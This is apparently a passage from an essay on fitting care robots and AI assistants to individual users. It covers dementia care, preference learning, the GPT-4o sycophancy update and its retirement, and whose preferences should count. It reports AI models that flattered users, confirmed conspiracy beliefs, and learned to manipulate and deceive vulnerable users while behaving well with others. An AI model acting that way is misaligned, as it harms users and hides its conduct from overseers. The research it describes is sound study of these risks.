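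Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) ran a much larger trial, *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. For ten weeks, some had PARO for 15 minutes three times a week, some had a PARO with its robotic features switched off, and some had usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working robot more than the switched-off one. On video, residents with the working robot also showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had usual care, but scores on a standard agitation questionnaire did not differ between the groups.

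This trial is especially informative because it included a switched-off seal. The seal made residents more likely to show some emotion whether it was on or off, so part of PARO's effect seems to come from having something soft to hold. A care home with little money could reasonably try a soft toy first.

The best-known figures for ElliQ are weaker evidence. The New York State Office for the Aging, which offered the device to more than 800 older residents, reported in 2023 that people used it over 30 times a day and that loneliness had fallen by 95%. The figures had no comparison group, and people who agree to try a talking device may be unusually likely to enjoy one. Frequent use also doesn't show that someone is less lonely, and neither does attachment to a chatbot.

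None of this evidence tests whether fitting a robot to the individual matters. Robinson and Moyle compared having a robot with not having one, or with having one that was switched off. To test the fitting itself, researchers would have to give some people a robot set to their own preferences and others the same robot with standard settings. *The Use of Socially Assistive Robots in the Design of Intelligent Cognitive Therapies for People with Dementia* (Tapus, Țăpuș and Matarić, 2009) came closer. Its robot led a song-recognition game and changed the difficulty to suit each player, but only a handful of people took part, too few to show whether the changes helped.

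### When someone else chooses the settings

*Granny and the Robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012) sets out six concerns about robots in the care of older people. Robots might reduce human contact, make people feel like objects, invade their privacy, restrict their liberty, and deceive or infantilise them. The sixth is how much control older people should have over a robot, since they might tell it to do something dangerous.

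A robot's settings can make several of these concerns worse or better. A care home could set a companion robot to talk more so that staff can visit less, or set it to suggest that a resident call a friend. Sharkey and Sharkey themselves thought that robots introduced with foresight and careful guidelines could make older people less dependent and give them more chances to socialise.

In *Care Robots and the Future of ICT-Mediated Elderly Care* (2016), Coeckelbergh replied to the gloomier predictions by disputing the assumptions that deception in care is always wrong and that robots necessarily deceive. Many people who enjoy PARO know that it is a machine, just as theatregoers know that they are watching actors. The reply is less convincing for someone with advanced dementia who believes that the seal is alive and worries about feeding it. Staff can at least avoid encouraging the belief, and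 take PARO away if it causes distress.

Relatives and staff often choose the settings because the user can't, or because nobody has shown the user how. A survey in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) suggests why this matters. It asked 21 young adults to imagine four household robots and rate how much control they would feel over each, on a five-point scale. Relative to a robot that the user steers, estimated ratings were about 0.9 points lower for one that acted by itself after learning from the user's demonstrations, 1.9 lower for one that followed the manufacturer's program, and 2.0 lower for one that a remote professional operated.

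People cared more about who had decided what the robot would do than about whether they had to operate it. The participants were students and other young people imagining robots, and an older person may feel differently about a daughter than about a stranger. But the result supports having the user teach the robot or approve its settings, even if someone else operates it.

Carers also have interests. The man who tested the feeding robot at home expected that his carers would offer to feed him instead if the robot took too long to set up, and he thought that would be reasonable. A robot that suits its user perfectly may go unused if it makes more work for carers. The question of how residents, relatives and staff should settle such disagreements extends beyond robots.

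### Monitoring that the user did not ask for

A robot that helps in the home usually needs cameras and microphones. The wheeled robot in Yang and Hodgson's trial carried three cameras, which its user needed to see what it was doing in another room. He had agreed to the trial and could see the pictures. When a family gives a parent a companion robot that also reports missed pills or quiet days, the parent may not have agreed to the reporting or be able to see what is reported.

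The parent may want the reminders but not the reports. Designers can offer these as separate settings, with the reports off until the user agrees. A single "care" setting would force someone to give up privacy to get help with their medicine. People with dementia may agree to a camera and later forget it is there, so the robot should show plainly when it is recording, and someone should ask them from time to time whether they still agree.

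### Preferences that change with dementia

Dementia makes all three kinds of preference harder to use. People may not remember what they said they wanted or be able to follow an explanation of the consequences. But whether a resident reaches for PARO or pushes it away probably still shows whether they like it, at least at that moment.

Current choices can also conflict with a lifetime of earlier ones. Suppose a retired engineer always said she would hate to end up cuddling a toy, and now smiles whenever staff bring her the seal. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes people formed while they were competent should guide their care after they no longer are. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser answered in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this could sacrifice the person who is there now to values she no longer holds or remembers.

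For a toy seal, Dresser's view seems right. The engineer enjoys it, it does her little harm, and staff can take it away at any time. Her earlier wishes should count for more in decisions that she can't easily reverse or can't notice, such as whether a robot sends recordings of her to her children. If she always guarded her privacy, the fact that she no longer objects to the camera is weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

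Staff can learn more about what she wants now by offering the seal at different times of day and noting how she responds. She may ignore it after a bad night but want it the next morning, and a robot that learned only from the first response would wrongly record that she preferred it quiet.

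## Language assistants fitted to the individual user

Most people who use a language assistant, such as ChatGPT, can tell it how to behave by typing a request. This makes assistants easier to fit to a person than cars or robot arms. The risk is also different, because an assistant that gives people what they like may flatter them or confirm a false belief without their noticing.

### Instructions, personalities and training

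The simplest way to fit an assistant to a user is with a written instruction. The user types "keep answers short" once, and the software adds it to every later conversation. Many assistants also have a memory that stores details from earlier conversations, such as the user's job. Both methods keep the model the same for everybody and change only the text it starts from.

Developers also offer ready-made styles. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, users could choose from four personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, according to TechRound. By January 2026, ChatGPT had base styles such as Friendly and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm (OpenAI, 2026). A study mode is a similar option, but it changes how much of an answer the user gets.

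Developers can also personalise the training. They usually train an assistant partly on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A personalised reward model also takes information about the user as input, so it can give the same answer different scores for different users.

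Instructions and menus require users to state their preferences, while a personalised reward model infers them from the user's choices. Such a model is useful when people can't describe the answer they want but recognise it when they see it.

### Why one reward model can fail two users

Suppose that Ann always prefers detailed answers and Ben always prefers short ones. Each compares 100 pairs of one detailed and one short answer, and the developer trains a reward model on the pooled results. Detailed answers win half of the 200 comparisons, so under the Bradley–Terry model the difference in score between the two kinds is log(0.5/0.5), which is zero. Although Ann and Ben are each consistent, the reward model predicts their next choices no better than a coin toss.

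Training on these scores favors neither kind of answer, and the assistant might end up writing medium-length answers that neither Ann nor Ben wants. If there were three people like Ann for every two like Ben, detailed answers would score higher, and an assistant trained to get the highest score would write them for everyone.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated agent in a maze. Some simulated users wanted it to go to one goal, and others wanted it to go to a different one. The ordinary reward model averaged their preferences, and the agent trained on it learned to go to the wrong place.

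### Variational preference learning

The solution that Poddar and colleagues propose, variational preference learning, adds the user to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log(P(X)/P(Y)) = *r*(X, *z*) − *r*(Y, *z*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and *z* is a short list of numbers that represents the user's taste. Suppose *z* is a single number, 1 for Ann and −1 for Ben, and a detailed answer scores *z* while a short one scores −*z*. The detailed answer's score minus the short one's is 2 for Ann and −2 for Ben, so the model predicts that Ann will choose the detailed answer 88% of the time and Ben 12%.

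Nobody has to tell the software what *z* is. It estimates *z* from the user's own choices:

1. The user compares a few pairs of answers.
2. A network called an encoder combines these choices into an estimate of *z*. The estimate is a probability distribution, so it can express how unsure the software still is.
3. The reward model takes an answer and a value of *z* and gives a score.
4. The developer trains one system on the scores for many values of *z*, with *z* as an input. When a new user arrives, the software estimates their *z* and the system behaves accordingly, without further training.

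The encoder and the reward model learn together. Training adjusts both to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of log P(the user's actual choice, given *z*) − KL(estimate of *z*, starting distribution)

The first term is higher when the scores predict each user's choices well. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimate of *z* has moved from a starting distribution shared by all users. Subtracting it makes the encoder less likely to overfit to a few choices.

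Comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. Scores of 100 and 50 predict the same choice as scores of 50 and 0, so different users' scores can be on very different scales, which makes it harder to train one system for all of them. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each score with a number between 0 and 1, the average probability that the user would prefer the option to others in the data.

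The software can also choose which pairs to ask about, since a pair everyone agrees on reveals nothing about a particular user. In simulated control tasks, asking about the most informative pairs gave the same performance with half as many questions.

The researchers tested how often the reward model predicted a user's choice between two answers. The table gives the results with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

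| Simulated users | Ordinary reward model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Two who rank four pets differently, only pairs they disagree on | 63% | 100% |
| The same two, all pairs | 95% | 100% |
| One who values helpfulness and one who values honesty | 50% | 75% |
| Four with different priorities | 53% | 61% |

In the second row, the ordinary model scores 95% overall because the two users mostly agree, but it does badly where their tastes conflict. A developer who checked only the overall figure would see no need to personalise the model.

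The users in these tests were simulated by fixed rules. The user who valued honesty always chose the answer with the higher honesty score. Preferences this consistent are much easier to detect than those of a person, who is sometimes tired or undecided. Even so, accuracy in predicting their choices fell from 75% to 61% when the number of users rose from two to four. The language tests only predicted choices and did not train an assistant.

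### Learning a real person's taste

PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known dataset on how real people differ. *PEARL* (2026) reports that PRISM's 1,500 participants rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. It describes PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user identities, preference profiles, numerical ratings and several answers to choose from.

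Participants in PRISM had their own conversations and rarely rated the same answers, so it gives no simple figure for how much their tastes differ. Researchers have to infer the differences by checking whether knowing who is rating helps them predict the ratings. *PEARL* reports that participants' stated preferences carry some information about their ratings.

Learning someone's taste from their ratings alone is harder. According to *EXACT* (2026), PRISM contains about 19.5 comparisons per person on average, and only about 10 for some. As a baseline for its own method, *EXACT* trained a separate reward model for each of ten randomly chosen people. Depending on the underlying language model, these reward models predicted people's choices correctly 50%, 55% or 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only ten people and about 20 comparisons each, chance alone could move these figures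 by several points.

Newer methods use what they have learned from other people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses meta-learning to train a reward model on many people so that it can adjust to a new person from a few examples. *PRISP* (2026) compared several methods as the number of examples from a user rose from 1 to 50. Its own method improved steeply, but the others improved little or not at all.

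Many of these tests leave out cases where the answers have similar ratings. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a version of PRISM without pairs whose quality ratings differ by less than 10%. *PEARL* kept only the 18.5% of interactions in which a person rated four answers and the ratings were well spread out. This makes the methods look more accurate than they would be in everyday use, although a wrong guess between two answers the user likes almost equally does little harm.

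For now, someone who wants short answers will probably get them sooner by asking for them. Inferring a preference from choices makes more sense when people can't put it into words and are willing to make enough comparisons.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and adjusted its personality several times. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

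The ChatGPT update included several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the users and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". On the Sunday after the launch, it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

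In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to give users greater control over the model's behavior. The second promise is less clearly a solution to sycophancy, because a user who enjoys flattery may use the added control to ask for more of it.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as its most advanced system and removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI gave no notice period. The older models disappeared from each account as soon as it got GPT-5.

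Many users were furious about GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user whose post received 10,000 upvotes. The user said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression and that "4o wasn't just a tool for me". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, points to another cause, the new software that chose which version of GPT-5 answered each question.

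OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users and that the company would watch how many people used it. By August 12, all paying users could choose it from the menu again. Willison recorded Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

In late September, users who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was passing emotional or sensitive messages to another model, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, said this was a safety measure. In November, people filed seven lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

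### Retirement and what followed

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI said it had brought the model back the previous August because some paying users needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to GPT-5 and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said these users' feedback had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and the new warmth controls.

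Some users did not accept the substitute. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on people trying to recreate the model. After the retirement, about thirty people held a vigil with paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. By October 11 a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, 量子位 reported. Campaigners had already reduced their demands in July, when a coalition asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded.

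OpenAI has also retired one of the newer models it offered instead. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that GPT-5.1, one of the two models shaped by the GPT-4o feedback, left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026. OpenAI has continued to work on style, and describes GPT-5.3 Instant as an update to tone, relevance and conversational flow that "directly reflects user feedback".

As of December 2026, software developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI will shut them down on January 14, 2027, three months after announcing the shutdown. The page announcing this also promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less.

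Other companies handle this differently. 量子位 points out that Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists, and that paying users can still use Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026.

### What GPT-4o's defenders did and did not prove

Users who defended GPT-4o had access to a more capable model and asked for the old one back. They paid for GPT-4o, moved their work back to it and protested when they lost it. These actions are stronger evidence of a preference than a rating given after three minutes of play, and they show that, for some people, higher task performance did not make up for losing a style they liked.

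But GPT-4o may not have been worse at what these people wanted. GPT-5's advantages in coding and mathematics matter little to someone who wants a sympathetic listener or help with a short story. The usual benchmarks may have left out what mattered to them, as journey time can for passengers in a car.

The number of such people is also uncertain. OpenAI's 0.1% probably understates it because, according to a February 2026 petition, free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all and ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. Even 0.1% could mean several hundred thousand people, since more than 800 million used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. The petition with nearly 24,000 signatures isn't a good count either, because many people who cared will never have seen it.

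The protests also mixed several complaints. A study of nearly 1,500 posts found that some people had built their work around GPT-4o and some regarded it as a companion. Others objected to losing the choice. To separate these complaints, OpenAI could have given volunteers GPT-4o and a warmer GPT-5 without saying which was which, and let them switch freely for a month. If they preferred the warmer GPT-5, then they had missed GPT-4o's style, which a setting could have supplied.

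Above all, the case can't show whether GPT-4o was good for the people who wanted it. VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the campaign to save the model was evidence of the problem, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. That argument is too broad, since it would imply that any product with loyal customers harms them. But OpenAI had learned in April that users' liking for a model doesn't prove it is good for them. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare, over time, the lives of people who kept the model and people who lost it.

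### Systems that learn to exploit their users

The main objection to training an assistant on approval is that the assistant can earn approval by influencing the person who rates it, as well as by giving better answers. If influencing the rater is easier, training will favor it, even though no developer intended that.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read 100 random conversations would expect only about two to involve vulnerable users. Williams and Carroll also warn that further safety training, or using another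 model to filter the training data, is less promising than it may seem.

The experiment shows that a system can learn to treat vulnerable users differently without anyone telling it who they are. It doesn't show how often this happens in products, because the users were simulated and the researchers chose settings in which manipulation would be rewarded.

Personalisation could make it easier for an assistant to exploit its user. A reward model that takes the user as an input has to distinguish between people, and the numbers in *z* could come to represent loneliness or gullibility as readily as a preference for short answers. A chess engine that models its partner's mistakes can use that model to help or to set traps. An assistant trained on approval could do the same, but the person it could trap is its own user.

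### Disempowering conversations and how people rated them

Anthropic has looked for harm of this kind in real conversations with its assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Merely losing a skill doesn't count, so someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

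Since a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, the assistant often confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy or a divine mission. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

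In most of these cases, the users asked for this kind of response. They sought confirmation, got it and built on it, or they asked for the exact words to send to a partner and sent them. Some later regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

To find out how people rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 others that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

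| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values | Well below average |

The contrast between the last two rows is the most useful result. Low ratings for actions against a user's values are unsurprising, because the researchers often identified those actions from expressions of regret. Users who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it, so they have no reason to complain. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but relying on ratings rewards harm that users don't notice.

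These ratings are limited evidence because most people never press either button, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked an answer for other reasons, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier's ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test with only four levels.

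The share of such conversations in the rated data also rose during 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or people had become more willing to confide in an assistant.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little as the groups grew, so the model neither strongly favored nor strongly penalized them. A reward model of this kind therefore seems safer than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it can't be relied on to prevent disempowering answers.

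The danger of telling people what they want to hear is greater for an assistant fitted to one person than for one trained on everyone's ratings. In a pooled reward model, ratings from users who dislike flattery offset ratings from those who enjoy it. A model fitted to someone who rewards every confirmation of a conspiracy theory would learn to favor confirmation, and no one else's ratings would correct it.

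### Training an assistant to leave people their choices

A developer could avoid the problem by not predicting what people like. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase its user's empowerment, which they define as how much a person's actions influence what happens next. This is much narrower than Sharma and colleagues' definition, since it doesn't involve true beliefs or authentic values.

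The assistant watches someone write a program and offers to continue the text. The person's empowerment at a given point is the mutual information between the next thing they write and the text that follows later:

empowerment = I(next piece of text; later text, given the text so far)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If anyone could guess the next few words, writing them adds almost no information, so the person has little influence while typing them. The assistant should write those words and stop when the person has a real decision to make.

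Mutual information is hard to calculate, so Ellis and colleagues use a simpler quantity that can't be smaller than it, namely how unpredictable the next piece of text is. They estimate this with an ordinary language model. From programs that someone has already written, they pick a random starting point and find the longest continuation that satisfies

−log<sub>2</sub> P(continuation, given the text so far) < η

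The threshold η determines how much text the assistant may suggest. If η is 0.32, the assistant may suggest a continuation only if the language model gives the whole of it a probability above about 0.8. Suppose the model gives the next four words probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. The first three together have a probability of about 0.92, but adding the fourth lowers it to about 0.46. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

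This training uses no ratings, so the assistant isn't rewarded for winning approval. In simulations, a language model acting as the programmer tried 554 programming problems. On average, it solved almost three times as many with the new assistant as with assistants trained to copy the next stretch of code regardless of how predictable it was.

Ellis and colleagues then recruited 18 people to work on a programming problem with two assistants. One had the new training, and the other was the same language model without it, limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which during the session.

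| Measure | New training | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| People who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| People who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 44 characters | 82 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in relevance was not statistically significant, but the differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were. These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the new assistant and about 21 from the baseline. The new assistant's main advantage was that it interrupted people less often with unwanted suggestions. The results from people show how much they liked the assistants and how they used them, but not whether they solved more problems.

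The experiment has other weaknesses. A language model wrote the training programs, so the assistant learned what is predictable in a machine's code rather than a person's. The researchers raised η to 4 for the 18 participants because people in a pilot had tended to prefer that setting. This lowered the probability required for a continuation to about 6%, so the assistant could complete much more than the obvious code. Training used no preferences, but the researchers still relied on people's preferences to choose the threshold and judge the result.

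Ellis and colleagues tested only competitive programming, with an assistant that completes code as someone types. Programmers increasingly hand whole tasks to agents, which then make hundreds of decisions without them. Ellis and colleagues expect the idea to extend to agents that take the steps a person would predictably take and leave the rest to that person. Such an agent would stop much more often than today's agents do, which some users would find annoying.

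### Why more options are not always better

Empowerment in this sense measures how much a person can influence, regardless of whether the influence is worth having. Someone who can bring about any of eight distinct outcomes, each equally likely, has 3 bits of influence, while someone with two such outcomes has 1 bit. But if the eight outcomes are recipes that all contain nuts, someone with a nut allergy would be better off with two safe recipes.

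Unpredictable choices may also be unimportant. For example, a variable's name is often hard to guess but makes no difference to what the program does. The method would leave that choice to the programmer, yet it might fill in a standard piece of code that contains a serious security flaw. The simpler quantity that Ellis and colleagues calculate can't distinguish important choices from unimportant ones, because it measures only how surprising a choice is.

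People also use assistants to hand off decisions. Someone who asks where to eat tonight may want one good suggestion, and a list of twenty would still leave them to choose. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is often reasonable, and they say that getting a person in acute crisis to safety should come before protecting their independence.

Some people want fewer options. A person trying to stop gambling might instruct an assistant never to help them find a betting site, however they ask. Obeying would leave them with less influence later than ignoring the instruction would, but that is what they asked for. An assistant trained only on their later ratings might learn to give in, because on a bad evening they would probably give it a thumbs-up for helping.

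## Whose preferences should count

If a gambler tells an assistant never to find a betting site and later orders it to find one, the assistant can't satisfy both preferences. Most disputes over a setting also involve other people. For example, a daughter may give a companion robot to a parent in a care home, who relies on a nurse to charge it. The robot's maker has already decided how talkative it can be. Some of these people have better claims than others, and wanting a particular setting may not be enough to justify it.

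### The user now and the user later

The preferences of the person using the system should count first. They usually know most about their own comfort and aims, and if the setting affects nobody else, they bear the results. Having the choice can also matter in itself. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, cites research in which restricting people's choices made a task feel less meaningful even when they performed better.

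The same person will also live with the results later, and may wish they had chosen differently. In the gambler's case, the earlier instruction should take priority, because the gambler gave it calmly and with this kind of evening in mind. But earlier wishes shouldn't always take priority. If someone asks an assistant at twenty to push them towards a career in law and no longer wants one at twenty-five, the assistant should stop pushing without an argument.

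*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to the user's past selves and none to their future selves. In its simulations, people did worse overall when systems were tied more tightly to past preferences. It suggests that systems could partly offset this by quickly updating their model of the user.

But quick updating would let the gambler undo the instruction on one bad evening. It would be better to ask users, when they give an instruction, whether it should bind them later and how they can cancel it. The gambler might require a week's notice, while the would-be lawyer could cancel at once. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for software agents that act for people, recommends similar questions for smaller matters. An agent that books flights might ask whether to keep an airport preference for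 future trips.

### Carers, payers and bystanders

Carers should have a say over the work that a setting creates for them. If a talkative robot needs charging twice a day, the nurse who has to charge it can reasonably object. People who pay can decide how much to spend, and an employer who pays for a coding assistant can insist that someone checks the code. But giving her mother a robot doesn't entitle a daughter to decide how her mother spends the afternoon.

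Relatives and carers often speak for the user as well as for themselves, and it helps to distinguish the two. If the daughter says that her mother would be lonely with a quieter robot, she is making a claim about her mother's interests, and her mother can dispute it. If she says that she worries less when the robot sends her reports, she is describing her own interest, which is real but doesn't outweigh her mother's privacy.

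Third parties have a strong claim, but only against settings that harm them. A pedestrian can demand that a car not endanger them, which is a reason to cap its speed, but has no say in how gently it takes corners. The size of the harm matters too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one person who would find it inconvenient to wear a mask and another who would become severely ill if the first did not. Counting the two preferences equally would produce a tie, but the second person's should clearly prevail.

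Some of those affected can't state a preference. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that small children and animals might need someone to represent them.

### The developer's share of the choice

The developer chooses first. It decides which settings exist, which one is the default and when to withdraw one, as ChatGPT's users found when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. It can't stay neutral, because a product has to start in some setting. It also has legitimate interests, such as avoiding legal liability, limiting the cost of maintaining old versions and refusing to build something it considers wrong.

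A developer may profit from the time people spend with its product, and it has much less at stake in any one user's life than the user does. Its commercial preference for a particular default should therefore count for little. The developer should be able to give a reason for the default that users could accept even if they knew how the company makes its money.

A default that suits the majority can be unfair to everyone else, even if they are free to change it, because they have to do the work of changing it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn that minority groups may need to adapt a system more than others do. They also complain that developers have typically trained language models on feedback from fewer than 100 people.

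Developers can also shape what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we judge a system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell whether it respected their wishes or taught them to want what it provides. Users might give the system the same rating in either case.

### Wanting only what is on offer

Many economists treat a person's preferences as the final word on what is good for that person. *Desire-fulfillment theory* quotes John Harsanyi, who wrote that "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". A great strength of this view is that it lets no one else decide what is good for us. But it is hard to accept when people want little because they have never been offered much.

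These are adaptive preferences, which Breakey defines in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* as preferences that people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what they can get. Jon Elster, who made the idea prominent, illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objected to how such a preference arises. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because wanting them was frustrating, without considering what they are like, so Elster concluded that the preference is not autonomous.

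Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum were more concerned that adaptive preferences can hide deprivation. People who have always been poor, ill or badly treated may say they are satisfied because they have learned to expect nothing better. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) discusses women in India who had long accepted lower pay than men for heavier work, and argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and be.

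Suppose someone who has been unable to use their arms for twenty years says they don't mind other people feeding them. Elster would ask how they came to feel that way, which may be impossible to find out. Nussbaum would ask whether they could eat without a caregiver if they wanted to. A designer of feeding robots can give them that option by lending them a robot for a month, then ask again how they feel about being fed by other people. If they still prefer the caregiver, they are at least choosing between real alternatives.

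Adapting to circumstances isn't always bad. Breakey notes that few writers would disregard adaptive preferences completely, and making peace with a loss can be wise. For example, a runner who takes up chess after an injury and comes to love it isn't mistaken to love it.

People's preferences are more suspect when whoever limited their options also benefits from people getting used to what is offered. Drivers who have never had a maximum-speed setting may not miss it, and someone who has only used a flattering assistant may find an honest one cold. If the company that limited the options then reports that its customers are content, that is very weak evidence that they would have chosen the same things given more options.

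One response to adaptation is to count only preferences that meet a stricter standard, such as being well informed. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* warns that this makes it easier to justify policies that override what people actually want. Offering more options is safer, because people who were happy with what they had can keep it.

### Norms that fit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers are wrong to aim at satisfying preferences. They argue that people build their preferences out of deeper values and reasons. Someone may want short answers because they value their time, but want a long one about their child's illness. Preferences are therefore useful evidence of what a person values, but they change, and they conflict from one situation to another. Some, such as a wish to hurt somebody, are unacceptable. To decide which preferences a system should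 act on, we need a standard that doesn't come from the preferences themselves.

They propose to take that standard from the system's social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant would have four main qualities:

- It would not assume that it knows what the person wants, or that a preference in one situation holds in another.
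- When a choice is hard, it would help the person understand the options without claiming to know which is best.
- It would sometimes put the person's values ahead of a passing request, while leaving those values free to change.
- It would respect other people, and might refuse a request to harm them.

By this standard, an assistant should probably keep refusing the gambler, at least until the gambler has had time to reconsider.

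Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers already do something like this, although they describe it as learning preferences. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or less harmful. That is a judgement of quality, which can differ from the rater's own taste, just as someone who dislikes thrillers can still recognise a good one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also don't object to learning preferences for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people can readily weigh price against quality.

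People would still have to agree on the norms for each role, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories, so adding up preferences would favor building it. Under a negotiated standard, copyright holders might be able to veto it. Where people can't agree and a system has little effect on others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let people run different systems.

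Roles are less definite than this suggests. Two good tutors could disagree about whether to give a tired adult the answer, and the argument over paternalism in teaching is largely about what a good tutor would do. Norms can also be unjust. For a long time, people expected a good nurse to obey doctors without question, and many nurses probably came to accept this. A standard based on social roles can therefore be shaped by the same adaptation that made preferences unreliable.

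Some evidence suggests that people want different things from different roles. In the experiments in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants preferred advisers whose reasoning matched their own, but this preference weakened when they considered the same advisers for roles with more autonomy. The tasks also differed, so autonomy may not explain the change. The finding also fits either theory, because both preferences and norms can depend on the role.

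### The reply from informed preferences

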